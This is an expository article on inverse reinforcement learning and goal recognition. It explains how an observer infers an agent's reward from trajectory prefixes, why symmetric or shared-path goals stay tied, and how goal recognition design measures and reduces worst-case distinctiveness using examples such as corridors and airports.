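# Identifying reward functions from few observed trajectories

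## What is inferred when an observer reads a goal from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. The inverse problem arises whenever the reward is unknown. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who studies physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer who records expert drivers. Several quite different goals may explain the same behaviour, and an observer who has seen only a little of it may have no grounds for choosing among them.

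A person walks down a corridor that ends in a fork, with a library to the left and a canteen to the right. An observer who sees the first three steps can infer that the walker is probably not heading for the front door, which is behind the walker. But someone going to either the library or the canteen would take the same three steps, so the observer still has no reason to favour one over the other.

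The corridor is an *environment*, which consists of a set of states (here, the places where the walker can stand), a set of actions (step forward, step back, stand still, turn left or right at the fork), and rules that give the probability of each next state after the walker acts. An environment does not include a reward. A *trajectory* is one observed sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and a *prefix* is the first part of a trajectory, such as the three steps above. The walker's *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of every action in every state, including states the walker never reaches on this walk. An observer of one walk sees the policy applied only in the states the walker visits.

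A *reward function* R gives a number to each move from one state to another, and so expresses what the agent is after. A *goal* is the special case that values reaching one particular outcome, such as arriving in the canteen. Rewards can also express aims with no single destination, for example a mild dislike of every step taken past a noisy printer. To compare a reward now with a reward later, the theory uses a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1. The total worth of a trajectory is

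R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

If the canteen is six steps away, arriving gives a reward of 10, and γ is 0.9, the reward comes with the sixth action and is discounted to 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. A smaller γ represents a more impatient walker.

### From reward to behaviour

No observer can get from steps to a goal without assuming something about how goals produce steps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioural model. The common ones all begin by putting a value on each action. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and behaving as well as possible from then on:

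Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the highest Q available there. In the corridor, with the canteen as the only thing worth reaching, a first step forward has a value of 5.90. Standing still for one step delays lunch by a step and has a value of 5.31. Stepping back wastes two steps, and its value is 4.78.

A perfectly optimal agent takes only actions with the highest value, so this walker goes forward with certainty. That certainty makes the model brittle, because a single step backwards gives the canteen hypothesis a probability of zero, however many forward steps follow. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that an optimal agent will typically use just one action in each state, and that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. A small change in the reward usually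 has no visible effect on behaviour, but occasionally it switches the agent to a different action. When two actions are equally good, any mixture of them is optimal, so an observer who wants probabilities has to add a convention, such as an even split.

People hesitate, forget things and turn round. A *Boltzmann-rational agent* takes every action with some probability and favours the better ones exponentially:

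π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β = 1, the walker steps forward 53% of the time, stands still 29% and steps back 17%. With β = 5 the figures are 94.7%, 4.9% and 0.3%. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows without limit the agent approaches perfect optimality. (Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, although here a higher number means less randomness.) Only differences in value matter in this formula, because adding the same amount to every Q in a state multiplies the top and the bottom alike. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer who knows neither cannot separate a strong desire pursued carelessly from a weak one pursued with care.

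Much of the theory uses a close relative of this model. Economists have long assumed that an agent always takes the option that is best at that moment, but that each option's value includes a random shock only the agent sees. Machine-learning researchers have instead assumed that the agent earns a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping its choices unpredictable. Kang shows that the two assumptions yield the same policy if the shocks follow a suitable Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, and the bonus is matched to it. No record of states and actions can then distinguish them. The policy has the exponential form above, but the agent values the next state at the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions there, rather than at the highest Q. This exceeds the highest Q by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Such an *entropy-regularised agent* therefore slightly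 favours states with many good options, unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent. The two agents behave the same when no further choices follow.

### From behaviour back to reward

Given a behavioural model, inference is a matter of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. For two candidate rewards R₁ and R₂,

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation under R₁ divided by its probability under R₂.

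Suppose a colleague is choosing between tea, coffee and water at a drinks machine. Under R₁, tea is worth 2, coffee 1 and water 0; R₂ swaps the values of tea and coffee. The choice has no further consequences, so each drink's Q equals its reward. With β = 1, the colleague picks tea 67% of the time under R₁ and 24% under R₂, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Most people in this office prefer coffee, so the observer begins with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of R₁. If the colleague picks tea, the odds rise to about 0.68 to 1, a probability of 40%. A second tea raises them to 1.85 to 1, or 65%. If the colleague then picks water, which has a probability of 9% under both rewards, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, a result called a *tie*.

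If the observer had assumed that the colleague was perfectly optimal, the first cup of tea would have been enough to decide between the two candidates. But the water would have had zero probability under both, so Bayes' rule could not have given a posterior. An error-free model identifies a goal faster, but it fails on ordinary behaviour.

The same arithmetic extends to sequences. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two sorts of factors: the agent's probabilities of acting and the environment's probabilities of moving from state to state. The environment works the same way whatever the agent wants, so its factors cancel, and the likelihood ratio of a whole trajectory is

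(π₁(a₀ | s₀) / π₂(a₀ | s₀)) × (π₁(a₁ | s₁) / π₂(a₁ | s₁)) × …

with π₁ and π₂ the policies that the two rewards produce. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each step adds its own piece of evidence. A step adds nothing when both policies give the action the same probability. The first step at which they differ is the *divergence* of the two candidates.

When there are more than two candidate reward functions, Bayes' rule assigns a probability to each. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir used this idea to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions and infer a probability distribution over reward functions. Unlike a single best guess, the distribution shows how much uncertainty remains. However, if several reward functions make all the data equally likely, their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the prior.

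### Origins

Control theorists studied the problem decades before it had its present name. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, took up one version, and a year later Kalman asked for all the performance measures under which a given control law is optimal. He answered this completely for linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs. In these systems, a stable control law is optimal for some cost exactly when the return difference, a measure of its feedback, never falls below one in absolute value at any frequency. Some control laws are therefore not optimal for any cost of this form. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, when they tried to recover utility functions from observed choices, as Cao and colleagues recount. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought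 the question into machine learning. According to an introduction on the forum LessWrong, one motive was that the rewards of humans and animals are not directly visible, and another was that a machine might learn a task from a demonstrator by first learning what the demonstrator values. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then gave the problem its standard formulation. They characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, and offered two algorithms for an observer who knows the entire policy and a third for the more realistic case of an observer who has only a finite set of trajectories. In every case they found that a large set of rewards fit, which they called degeneracy. They chose among these rewards with a heuristic that prefers the one under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives, but this does not show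 that the other candidates are wrong. A current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), still treats this difficulty, now called reward ambiguity, as central to the subject.

### When data cannot separate two rewards

Skalse and Abate make the notion of ambiguity exact. Let f be the map from reward functions to observable data: give it a reward, and it returns what an observer with unlimited patience would see of an agent with that reward. For an agent that acts at random, f returns the probabilities of the possible observations. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are then indistinguishable by data of this kind exactly when

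f(R₁) = f(R₂).

The map f thus sorts all reward functions into groups. From data of the given kind, an observer can learn which group contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is. A reward is *identifiable* from the data, up to a stated set of differences, if the members of each group differ only in those ways. For example, if the members of each group differ only by a constant added to every reward, the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

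A tie on one observation is a weaker condition than f(R₁) = f(R₂). The purchase of water did not change the odds between tea and coffee, but the two rewards predict different orders over time, so an observer who kept watching would soon tell them apart. When f(R₁) = f(R₂), every possible observation of that kind is a tie. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) stresses that several rewards often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data.

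Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Any reward that produces the right walk is enough for a robot to repeat it in the same building, but explaining why the person walks, or predicting what they would do if the canteen closed, requires narrowing down the reward further. Cao and colleagues trace this concern to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a pattern fitted to past decisions will mislead once a policy changes.

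The definition also allows a ranking of data. Skalse and Abate prove that if one kind of data can be computed from another, it is never the less ambiguous of the two. Four kinds, from weakest to strongest, recur in the literature:

1. A prefix. The observer has seen the walker take a few steps towards the fork.
2. A whole trajectory. The observer has followed the walker through the fork to wherever the walk ended, and can recover any prefix by cutting the record short.
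3. The full policy in one environment. The observer knows what the walker would do from every position in the building, and with what probability. Together with the rules of the environment, this fixes the probability of every trajectory.
4. Policies in several environments. The observer knows how the same person, with the same reward, behaves in buildings with different layouts. Amin, Jiang and Singh study a setting of this sort, in which a machine acts for a human in one task after another and receives a demonstration each time its choice surprises the human.

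A single trajectory can reveal the full policy if it runs long enough. Cao and colleagues estimate π(a | s) as the fraction of visits to s in which the agent takes action a, and this estimate converges on the true probability if every state keeps recurring. An entropy-regularised agent keeps revisiting every state in any environment where each state is reachable from every other, because it eventually tries every action. An optimal walker who goes straight to lunch and stays there does not keep revisiting every state, so most of the walker's policy remains unobserved. Each of the four kinds of data leaves a different ambiguity.

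## Why do two goals beyond a shared step stay tied?

A prefix is the weakest of these four kinds of data, and we can calculate how weak it can be in the corridor with the library and the canteen. Suppose the walker starts four steps before the fork, with the library two steps to the left of the fork and the canteen two steps to the right. Every action, including standing still, gives a reward of −1 until the walker reaches the goal, and γ is 1, so later rewards aren't discounted. The value of an action is then minus the number of actions in the shortest trip that starts with it.

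| Place | Action | Value if the goal is the library | Value if the goal is the canteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | step forward | −6 | −6 |
| Start | stand still | −7 | −7 |
| Start | step back | −8 | −8 |
| Fork | step left | −2 | −4 |
| Fork | step right | −4 | −2 |
| Fork | stand still | −3 | −3 |
| Fork | step back | −4 | −4 |

At the start, the values for the two goals are the same, so a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 steps forward with a probability of 66.5% under either goal. The likelihood ratio of that step is therefore 1. After one step, every value has risen by 1 but the gaps between them are unchanged, so the next ratio is also 1. After four such steps, the observer's odds are the same as the prior odds, for example 1 to 1.

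The paths diverge at the fifth step, when the walker at the fork turns left 61% of the time if the goal is the library and 8% of the time if it is the canteen. The ratio of these probabilities is exp(−2β) / exp(−4β), or e²ᵝ, because the sums in the denominators are equal. With β = 1 the ratio is about 7.4, so a step to the left raises the probability of the library from 0.5 to 0.88. A second step to the left multiplies the odds by 7.4 again and raises the probability to 0.98. If the walker instead steps back to the fork, the odds fall by the same factor and return to exactly 1 to 1. Pausing at the fork leaves the odds unchanged, because standing still is equally probable under both goals.

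Filming more walks does not break the tie between the library and the canteen. If an observer films the first four steps of a hundred walks to the same place, each of the four hundred steps has a likelihood ratio of one between the two goals, so their product is also one. The films do improve the observer's estimate of β, and they count heavily against other goals. For a walker who wants the front door, which is behind the start, each forward step is a mistake. Each such step favours the library and the canteen equally over the door, by a factor of 7.4, and four steps favour them by a factor of about 3,000. The tie also remains when β is uncertain, provided the observer's beliefs about β are the same for both goals.

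### Mirror images

The factor of 1 does not depend on the Boltzmann formula. A reflection across the corridor's middle line swaps the library with the canteen and left turns with right turns, but leaves every step along the corridor unchanged. Because the two tasks differ only by this reflection, an agent that ignores which side is called left must walk the corridor in the same way for both goals.

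Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, supply the definition that makes this exact. A Markov decision process is an environment together with a reward function. Two such processes are isomorphic if they are the same except for the labels on their states and actions. The relabelling consists of a map f, which pairs each state of one process with one state of the other, and for each state s a map gₛ, which pairs up the actions available there. In the notation of Mahajan and Tulabandhula (2017), in *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, where a reward may depend on the state an action leads to, the maps must satisfy

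P(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = P(s, a, s′)

R₂(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = R₁(s, a, s′),

with P the probability of reaching s′ from s by action a. If R₁ and R₂ are the same reward, the relabelling is a symmetry of the process, which Ravindran and Barto call an automorphism. A tie needs two different rewards in one environment. Their own example is a grid of 25 squares with a goal in the north-east corner. Moving the goal to the south-east corner gives an isomorphic problem: the top half of the grid trades places with the bottom half, north trades with south, and east and west stay as they are.

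Now suppose that a relabelling turns R₁ into R₂ and leaves the observed prefix alone, so that f(s) = s and gₛ(a) = a for every state and action in it. Ravindran and Barto prove that corresponding actions have the same optimal value. The proof works up from short horizons. With one action left to take, the values are simply the rewards, which match by the second condition. If the values match with m actions left, the two conditions together make them match with m + 1. A Boltzmann-rational agent turns equal values into equal probabilities, so

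π₂(gₛ(a) | f(s)) = π₁(a | s).

The relabelling changes nothing on the prefix, so the equation reduces to π₂(a | s) = π₁(a | s). Every step of the prefix therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for any β and γ.

The argument uses the Boltzmann formula only to turn values into probabilities, and any other rule that depends only on the dynamics and the rewards would also work. The agent may plan only three steps ahead, or choose at random half the time. Its next action may even depend on everything it has done so far, because the relabelling also leaves the past unchanged.

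Symmetries like these help a machine learn a task, since whatever it learns about one half of the environment holds for the other half. *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications* (Zinkevich and Balch, 2001) presents algorithms that copy values between symmetric pairs of states and actions. In one of Mahajan and Tulabandhula's grid worlds, an agent that detected and used symmetries needed about 37 episodes to settle on the best policy, compared with 136 for an agent that did not. But symmetry makes it harder for an observer to work out another agent's goal, because behaviour that suits one half suits the other equally well.

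A flight of stairs on the way to the library would spoil the reflection used in the argument, but the tie might survive on other grounds, as the next examples show. A more promising way to break the tie is to record the walk in finer detail. If the corridor is wide and the observer can see that the walker keeps to the left-hand wall, the mirror moves the observed path to the right-hand wall, and the proof no longer applies. Dragan and Srinivasa use this deliberately in *Generating Legible Motion*, where a robot exaggerates its movement towards the object it is about to grasp. A library book under the walker's arm has a similar effect, because carrying it would not serve the same purpose on a trip to the canteen.

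### Ties without symmetry

Symmetric goals stay tied, but asymmetric goals can too. If the canteen is ten steps beyond the fork instead of two, it is 14 steps from the start, and the values of stepping forward, standing still and stepping back become −14, −15 and −16, against −6, −7 and −8 for the library. Each value is 8 lower, but a Boltzmann-rational agent's action probabilities depend only on the differences between values, so they stay the same. The first step to the left still multiplies the odds by 7.4. In general, two rewards produce the same action probabilities in a state, for a given β, exactly when Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a) is the same for every action a available there.

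Work on goal recognition, which tries to infer where an agent is heading from its movements so far, often skips the policy and scores the path directly. The score is the *excess cost* of the path for each candidate goal:

excess cost = cost so far + cheapest remainder − cheapest total,

where the remainder runs from the agent's present position to the goal and the total runs from the start to the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa make the probability of a goal proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of minus this quantity. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, use the same quantity with a slightly different curve. The idea is still current: Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, compute how the score for a robot's goal changes from one moment to the next, as one of seven clues to when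 a person will step in and correct the robot. For a step along a cheapest route, the change is a factor of 1.

Any prefix that lies on an optimal path to both goals has an excess cost of zero for both, so the score leaves them tied, however far away each is. Goals also stay tied if the agent has wasted the same amount on the way to each. The cost so far is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect their ranking, so Masters and Sardina also use a shorter formula, the lowest cost from the present position to the goal minus the lowest cost from the start to the goal. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes this formula as depending only on the first and last observations. In Masters and Sardina's example, a passenger has criss-crossed an airport terminal to buy a paper and a coffee, and the formula ranks the boarding gates in the same order whether or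 not anyone observed the route. By this score, a walker who paced the corridor for an hour before stopping at the fork is as ambiguous as one who has just arrived.

The excess-cost score and the Boltzmann-rational agent agree in the corridor, but not everywhere. With undiscounted costs, the value an action loses equals the excess cost it adds, so the numerators of the Boltzmann formula multiply to exp(−β × excess cost). The score leaves out the denominators, which depend on the agent's other options. In the corridor those options are equally bad for both goals, but on an open floor they may not be. Suppose a person can move one square at a time north, south, east or west. A kiosk is two squares north, and a bench is one square north and one east. The person steps north. Both goals were two steps away and are now one step away, so the excess cost is zero for both and the score leaves them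 tied. But north was the only good first move towards the kiosk, while a person heading for the bench could equally well have gone east. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 goes north 71% of the time when heading for the kiosk and 44% when heading for the bench, which brings the kiosk's probability to 62%. Assuming instead an optimal agent that splits evenly between equally good moves gives 67%.

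An older formula by Ramirez and Geffner reflects this difference. It uses the shortest path that does not match the observations instead of the shortest path overall. Avoiding the square to the north would add two steps for someone heading for the kiosk and none for someone heading for the bench, and with β = 1 this gives the kiosk 64%. Masters and Sardina prove that the two formulas give different values only when every shortest path to a goal fits the observations, and they argue that equal ranks should be expected in that case. Whether that is right depends on how the agent chooses between equally good routes. The step is evidence for the kiosk if this person chooses at random, but not if they always go north first when there is a choice. The older formula breaks down in the corridor because no path to either goal avoids it, which makes the length of the alternative path infinite. Assigning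 both goals the same large finite value restores the tie.

### A slow leak from discounting

Discounting can turn an exact tie into a near tie. Suppose the walker receives a single reward of 1 on arrival instead of a penalty for each step, with γ at 0.9 and β at 10, and the library is six steps from the start and the canteen seven. If the walker can only step forward or back, the first forward step has a probability of 75.4% if the goal is the library and 73.3% if it is the canteen, a ratio of 1.03. The nearer reward is discounted less, so a wasted step loses more value and the walker wastes fewer steps. The ratio is about 1.03 for each of the four steps to the fork, where the odds reach 1.12 to 1 in favour of the library, a probability of 53%. Allowing the walker to stand still raises the ratio to about 1.04 a step and the final probability to 54%.

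Repeated recordings can now help distinguish the two goals, which they could not do in an exact tie. If the observer knew β and the size of both rewards exactly, a hundred recordings of the same four forward steps would raise the odds to about 110,000 to 1. However, a canteen worth 1.11 at seven steps has the same value as a library worth 1 at six, everywhere in the corridor, which makes the tie exact again. A β of 11.1 for trips to the canteen would also restore the tie. An observer who cannot rule out differences of 11% therefore cannot rely on the leak, however long the record. A perfectly optimal walker leaks nothing, because it steps forward with certainty in either case.

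### Outcomes the agent passed over

So far each candidate has been a single goal, but an agent usually has preferences over several outcomes. Suppose the left branch leads to A, and the right branch leads to a second fork with B on one side and C on the other. All three are equally far from the start, and the agent makes no mistakes and is never indifferent between two outcomes. There are six possible rankings. When the agent walks left to A, the observer can discard the four that don't put A first. The remaining two are A over B over C and A over C over B. The agent was certain to take this walk under either ranking, so they are tied.

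Unlike the tie in the corridor, this one remains even after we observe the whole walk, because the agent never reaches the fork where the paths to B and C separate. Noise does not break the tie either, by the symmetry argument. Swapping B and C at the second fork leaves the walk to A unchanged, so the walk has the same probability under any reward as it does when the values of B and C are swapped.

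Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, wrote puzzles with both kinds of tie. They asked people to judge which of three trophies a game-show contestant called Alice wanted. In one puzzle, the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door, the bronze trophy is behind a red door, and a key opens only doors of its own colour. Alice picks up a red key, which suggests she wants bronze. Nothing in the description separates gold from silver, the two she has passed over, and watching her collect the bronze trophy would not show which of them she prefers. In another puzzle, gold and silver are behind a green door, and a key opens only doors of a different colour. Alice again picks up a red key, which now suggests she wants gold or silver. The two are still tied, but now as the leading candidates, and watching her go through the green door and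 choose a trophy would show which one she wants.

To rank B and C, the observer needs a second trajectory in which A is closed and the agent has to choose between them. The same procedure works for any number of outcomes. The observer offers all n, notes which one the agent picks, closes it, and repeats with the rest. After n − 1 choices, only one outcome is left and the ranking is complete. No sequence of choices can do it in fewer, because each of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs in the ranking needs a choice of its own. For example, to establish that the third-ranked outcome beats the fourth, the observer must see the agent pick the third when the fourth is available and the top two are not. If each choice is between only two outcomes, the number needed is generally larger. Four outcomes can then require five choices rather than three.

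The assumptions of equal costs and no mistakes both matter here. If A is two steps away, B is six, and each step costs 1, an agent may choose A even if it values A nearly four units less than B. If the agent makes mistakes, a single choice of B over C is only weak evidence that it prefers B. Even without mistakes, the choices reveal only the order of the outcomes, so an agent that slightly prefers A to B makes the same choices as one that cares about almost nothing but A.

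### What a prior can do

An observer in the corridor at noon may reasonably start at 9 to 1 for the canteen. The tie doesn't change these odds, so after four steps the observer is still 90% sure of the canteen, entirely because of the time of day. A second observer, who knows that the walker has an essay to finish, may start at 9 to 1 for the library. Watching the first four steps brings the two observers no closer to agreement. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes a program that uses its prior over goals until the first valid observation arrives. In the corridor, the odds between the library and the canteen are still the prior odds after four valid observations.

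A prior can favour one of two mirror-image goals only if it uses information that breaks the symmetry, such as the time of day, a sign on a door or a record of where the walker went last week. A general preference for simple goals does not break the symmetry if both goals are equally simple. Past walks are often the best source of information, but they help only if the observer saw where they ended and has some reason to think that today's goal resembles the earlier ones.

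When there are other candidate goals, the effect of a prior is easy to mistake for evidence. Suppose the observer starts with 10% on the library, 30% on the canteen and 60% on the front door behind the walker. With the step costs used at the start and β = 1, four forward steps change these probabilities to 25%, 75% and 0.05%. The canteen's probability rises even though no step was evidence for it over the library, because the two goals split the probability lost by the door in their original ratio of 3 to 1.

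After the paths diverge, the prior and the data favor different goals. The observer who began with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the canteen still gives it a 55% probability after the walker's first step to the left, and 14% after the second.

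## How long can a goal stay hidden in a given environment?

The four uninformative steps in the corridor result from the building's layout, so a designer could count them before anyone walked in. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) turned this count into a general measure of an environment and looked for small changes that reduce it. This helps when someone controls a layout and wants to know early where people are heading, for example in an airport, or in a home where a monitoring system should notice a resident approaching a hot oven.

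Their first version assumes that the agent always takes a shortest route to its goal, that the outcome of each action is certain, and that the observer sees every action. A path is *non-distinctive* if shortest routes to at least two goals begin with it. *Worst-case distinctiveness*, or wcd, is the length of the longest non-distinctive path. Despite the name, a high value means that the goals are hard to tell apart. If the wcd is 4, an agent can take at most four steps while leaving more than one goal possible.

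### The airport

Passengers enter a room five squares wide and five squares deep through the middle of the near wall. The gate for domestic flights is in the far left corner, and the gate for international flights is in the far right corner. Passengers move one square at a time, forwards, backwards or sideways. The shortest routes to either gate take four steps forward and two sideways, in any order. If passengers take a shortest route, their first sideways step reveals which gate they are heading for. The longest non-distinctive path therefore runs four steps straight ahead to the far wall, so the wcd is 4.

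A single barrier directly in front of the entrance reduces the wcd to 0, because passengers have to turn left or right with their first step. Nobody has to walk further, since five of the 15 shortest routes to each gate already begin with a sideways step. Keren and colleagues require that no redesign lengthen the shortest route to any goal. The corridor with the library and the canteen also has a wcd of 4, but no barrier can lower it, because every route to either place uses the same four steps.

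The wcd is a pessimistic measure because it gives the longest an observer may have to wait for certainty. A passenger who picks one of the 15 routes at random goes straight to the far wall only one time in 15, and takes 1.3 steps forward on average before turning. A non-distinctive path may also carry evidence, like the step north that favoured the kiosk over the bench, so the odds may start to shift well before the observer is certain.

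### Finding the longest shared path

Every prefix of a non-distinctive path is also non-distinctive, because if the path begins a shortest route to each of two goals, any shorter beginning of it does too. So once an optimal agent's path fits only one goal, no later step can make it fit another. This makes the wcd easier to compute, because a search can abandon a path as soon as it becomes distinctive.

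The wcd also cannot exceed the distance from the start to the second-farthest goal. Two agents with different goals can share a route only until one of them arrives, so they share at most the distance to the nearer goal. This limit is largest for the two farthest goals. If three goals are 3, 7 and 20 steps away, the wcd is at most 7, and it reaches 7 only if the second goal lies on a shortest route to the third. In the airport, the limit is 6 and the actual value is 4.

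The first of the two algorithms that Keren and colleagues propose is a breadth-first search, which examines all paths of one step, then all paths of two steps, and so on:

1. Start with the empty path, which fits every goal.
2. Extend each surviving path by every available action.
3. For each extended path, use a planning program to find the cheapest remainder to each goal that the path fitted before. Keep the goal if the steps taken plus the remainder equal the cheapest total, which means that the path has an excess cost of zero.
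4. Discard the path if fewer than two goals remain.
5. When no paths are left to extend, return the length of the longest survivor.

In the airport, the search keeps the step forward and discards the sideways steps. It does the same at each of the next three squares. At the far wall it discards every extension, so it returns 4. The method is slow on larger problems because it must solve several planning problems for every path it examines.

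The second algorithm, latest-split, needs only one planning problem for each pair of goals. It models two agents that start in the same place with different goals. They must move together until they take an action called a split, which has no cost, and they move separately after that. A separate step has a cost of 1, and a joint step has a cost of 2 − ε instead of 2, where ε is a small discount. An ordinary planning program then finds the lowest-cost way to get both agents to their goals, and the number of steps before the split is the wcd. With ε = 0.1, the total cost is 12 if the agents split at the airport entrance and 11.6 if they walk to the far wall together.

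The discount has to be small because a large one would reward detours. Suppose two gates are each five steps from the entrance along separate passages, and one further step connects the gates. The first step reveals the goal, so the true wcd is 0, and two agents who split immediately have a combined cost of 10. They could also walk to the first gate together, after which one of them takes the connecting step, for a combined cost of 5(2 − ε) + 1, or 11 − 5ε. With ε = 0.3 this detour costs 9.5, so the planner chooses it and the algorithm wrongly reports a wcd of 5. With ε = 0.1 it costs 10.5, and the algorithm gives the right answer. In general, a detour adds at least one whole step, so the discounts must add up to less than one step. The shared part cannot be longer than c, the cost of the second most costly goal, so a discount below 1/c is always safe. This limit is 1/5 here and 1/6 in the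 airport.

If there are more than two goals, the algorithm runs once for each pair and takes the highest result. Putting all n agents into one problem would require up to 2ⁿ − 1 versions of each action, one for every group that might move together.

### Removing actions

A barrier removes an action from the environment. Removals can only delete routes, so if the shortest route to each goal stays the same length, no new route becomes a shortest one and the wcd cannot rise. The simplest way to find the best redesign is to try each removal alone, then every pair, and so on. Keren and colleagues avoid most of this work by trying only actions that appear in the two plans that determine the current wcd. Any other removal leaves both plans and their shared beginning intact, so it cannot lower the wcd.

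They tested both algorithms and both ways of choosing removals on 710 problems from four domains, with a 30-minute limit per run. The times below are averages for computing the wcd, and the last two columns refer to the faster way of choosing removals.

| Domain | Problems | Breadth-first search | Latest-split | Problems with reduced wcd | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 94 | 20.3 s | 0.4 s | 21% | 3.45 steps |
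| IPC-Grid+, from a planning competition | 163 | 7.4 s | 1.4 s | 47% | 3.36 steps |
| Deliveries | 220 | 59.6 s | 27.5 s | 14% | 3.46 steps |
| Spelling words with blocks | 233 | 45.6 s | 1.9 s | 9% | 1 step |

In one IPC-Grid+ problem, removing a single move cut the wcd from 4 to 0. Removing moves lowered the wcd in only a minority of problems in every domain, and lack of computing time explains only some of the failures. In grid navigation, the search finished on 95% of the problems but lowered the wcd in only 21%, so most of those layouts resemble the corridor, where no removal lowers the wcd without making someone walk further.

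### Wasted steps, hidden actions and chance

People do not always take the shortest route. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extended the measure to agents that waste steps, either carelessly or on purpose. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) give each agent a budget of extra cost. In their airport example, a budget of two extra steps raises the wcd to 6. A passenger can step left, forward, and then right to return to the middle column, and continue to the far wall. After these six steps both gates are two steps away, so reaching either one takes eight steps in total, which is within the budget. The barrier at the entrance no longer helps, because this route goes around it.

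Three barriers bring the wcd back to 0, provided passengers do not turn back. If the barriers block the way forward from the entrance and from the squares on either side of it, a passenger has to walk to a side wall before going forward. Crossing to the other gate from there would waste four steps, which exceeds the budget.

Even a small budget of wasted steps can greatly increase wcd. When the 2019 study raised the budget from zero to three steps, the average wcd rose from 0 to 8.3 in a set of small delivery problems and from 1.2 to 8.5 in a set of warehouse problems. A Boltzmann-rational agent has no limit on wasted steps, so every path is non-distinctive. The observer can never be certain of the agent's goal and can only estimate how far the odds have moved.

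Hidden actions can also prevent an observer from recognising a goal even when the agent's behaviour fits only that goal. *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) illustrates this with a truck and three packages. The truck and packages 1 and 2 start at the first depot, and package 3 starts at the second. One task is to take package 1 to the second depot and packages 2 and 3 to the third. The other is to take package 1 to the third depot and package 3 to the first. If the observer sees every action, the wcd is 1, because both tasks require the truck to load package 1 and the next action separates them.

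Now suppose a roof hides all loading and unloading. In both tasks, the truck drives from the first depot to the second and then to the third, and only a drive back to the first depot reveals which task it is doing. The truck can complete all eight actions of the first task without the observer recognising the task, so the wcd is 8. A sensor that detects the loading of package 2 brings the wcd back to 1.

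To compute the wcd here, Keren and colleagues modify latest-split so that one of the two imagined agents also gets a discount for hidden actions it takes alone. In their experiments, hiding a random 20% of actions raised the average wcd modestly, from 10.4 to 11.1 in grid navigation and from 2.1 to 2.8 in the block problems. Hiding all loading and unloading in a set of delivery problems raised it from 3.77 to 4.87. With four changes allowed, removing actions reduced this to 3.8, adding sensors to 3.9, and combining the two to 3.34. In the intrusion-detection problems of the 2019 study, removing actions never lowered the wcd, but when some actions were hidden, adding sensors lowered it in 71% of cases.

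How long a goal can stay hidden is harder to define when actions have chance outcomes. *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes* (Wayllace, Hou and colleagues) considered robots whose wheels may slip, so that the same action can lead to different places. Its measure was meant to be the largest expected number of actions before the goal becomes clear, but Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, found that the formal definition did not match this intention, and corrected it. They also proposed expected-case distinctiveness, which weights each goal by its probability of being the true one. Wayllace and Yeoh (2022), in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, combined chance outcomes with agents that make a limited number of suboptimal choices.

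A more recent method, presented in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024), does not require agents to be close to optimal. It takes a general model of how the agent behaves and adjusts the environment by gradient-based optimisation, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that improves the result. Experiments with human participants confirmed that the method can produce environments in which people's goals are easier to recognise.

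### Redesign for other purposes

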